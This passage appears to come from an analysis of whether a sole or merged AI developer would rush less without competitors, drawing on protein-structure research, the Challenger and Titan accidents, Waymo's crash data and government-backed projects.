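The desire to be first probably carries over best to AI developers. Many people at frontier developers are scientists, and they also want credit for discoveries. Hill and Stein's survey may be a fair guide to how much of their personal hurry comes from rivals, because scientists also have reasons besides rivalry to finish their projects. The survey does not measure the effects of investors or debts.

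A lone player in the race game loses nothing by being safe, and a Chilean station without competitors gains no customers by being lenient. A sole AI developer, however, would still miss revenue during a delay. Evidence from the game and the stations therefore exaggerates how much less a developer would rush without competitors.

Mistakes are also easier to repair in some fields than in others. When a team publishes a poor protein structure, other teams usually improve on it later. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost a total of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971, a large but not catastrophic sum. An AI developer that knew its mistakes could be irreversible would have a much stronger reason than a biologist to be careful.

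A developer without competitors could still rush if it underestimated the danger. Stockton Rush was on board the Titan submersible, so he had a strong reason to avoid an accident, but he went ahead because he misjudged the danger. At the time of the Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 flights, while some of its engineers put it at about one in 100, which was much closer to the true risk. Most formal models assume that developers know how dangerous their technology is, but removing competitors would not correct a developer's mistake about the danger.

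Minor crashes happen often enough that Waymo could count them, see within months whether a change had made its cars safer, and correct its own judgement. AI developers cannot learn about catastrophes this way, so a sole developer could feel as confident as Waymo with much less reason to.

The Shuttle is probably the closest parallel to a merged, government-backed AI project. Such a project would also depend on politicians for its budget, and might have to promise them results by a certain date. If the whole country relied on its models, every delay would affect everyone waiting for a better one. The merger itself would create these pressures, which could replace some of the competitive pressure it removed.

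These fields have no equivalent of an AI model that helps build its successor. Space shuttles did not help design later shuttles, and a solved protein structure speeds up later work only a little. Evidence from these fields is therefore more useful for predicting when a sole developer would release a model than for predicting how quickly it would use that model to develop the next one.
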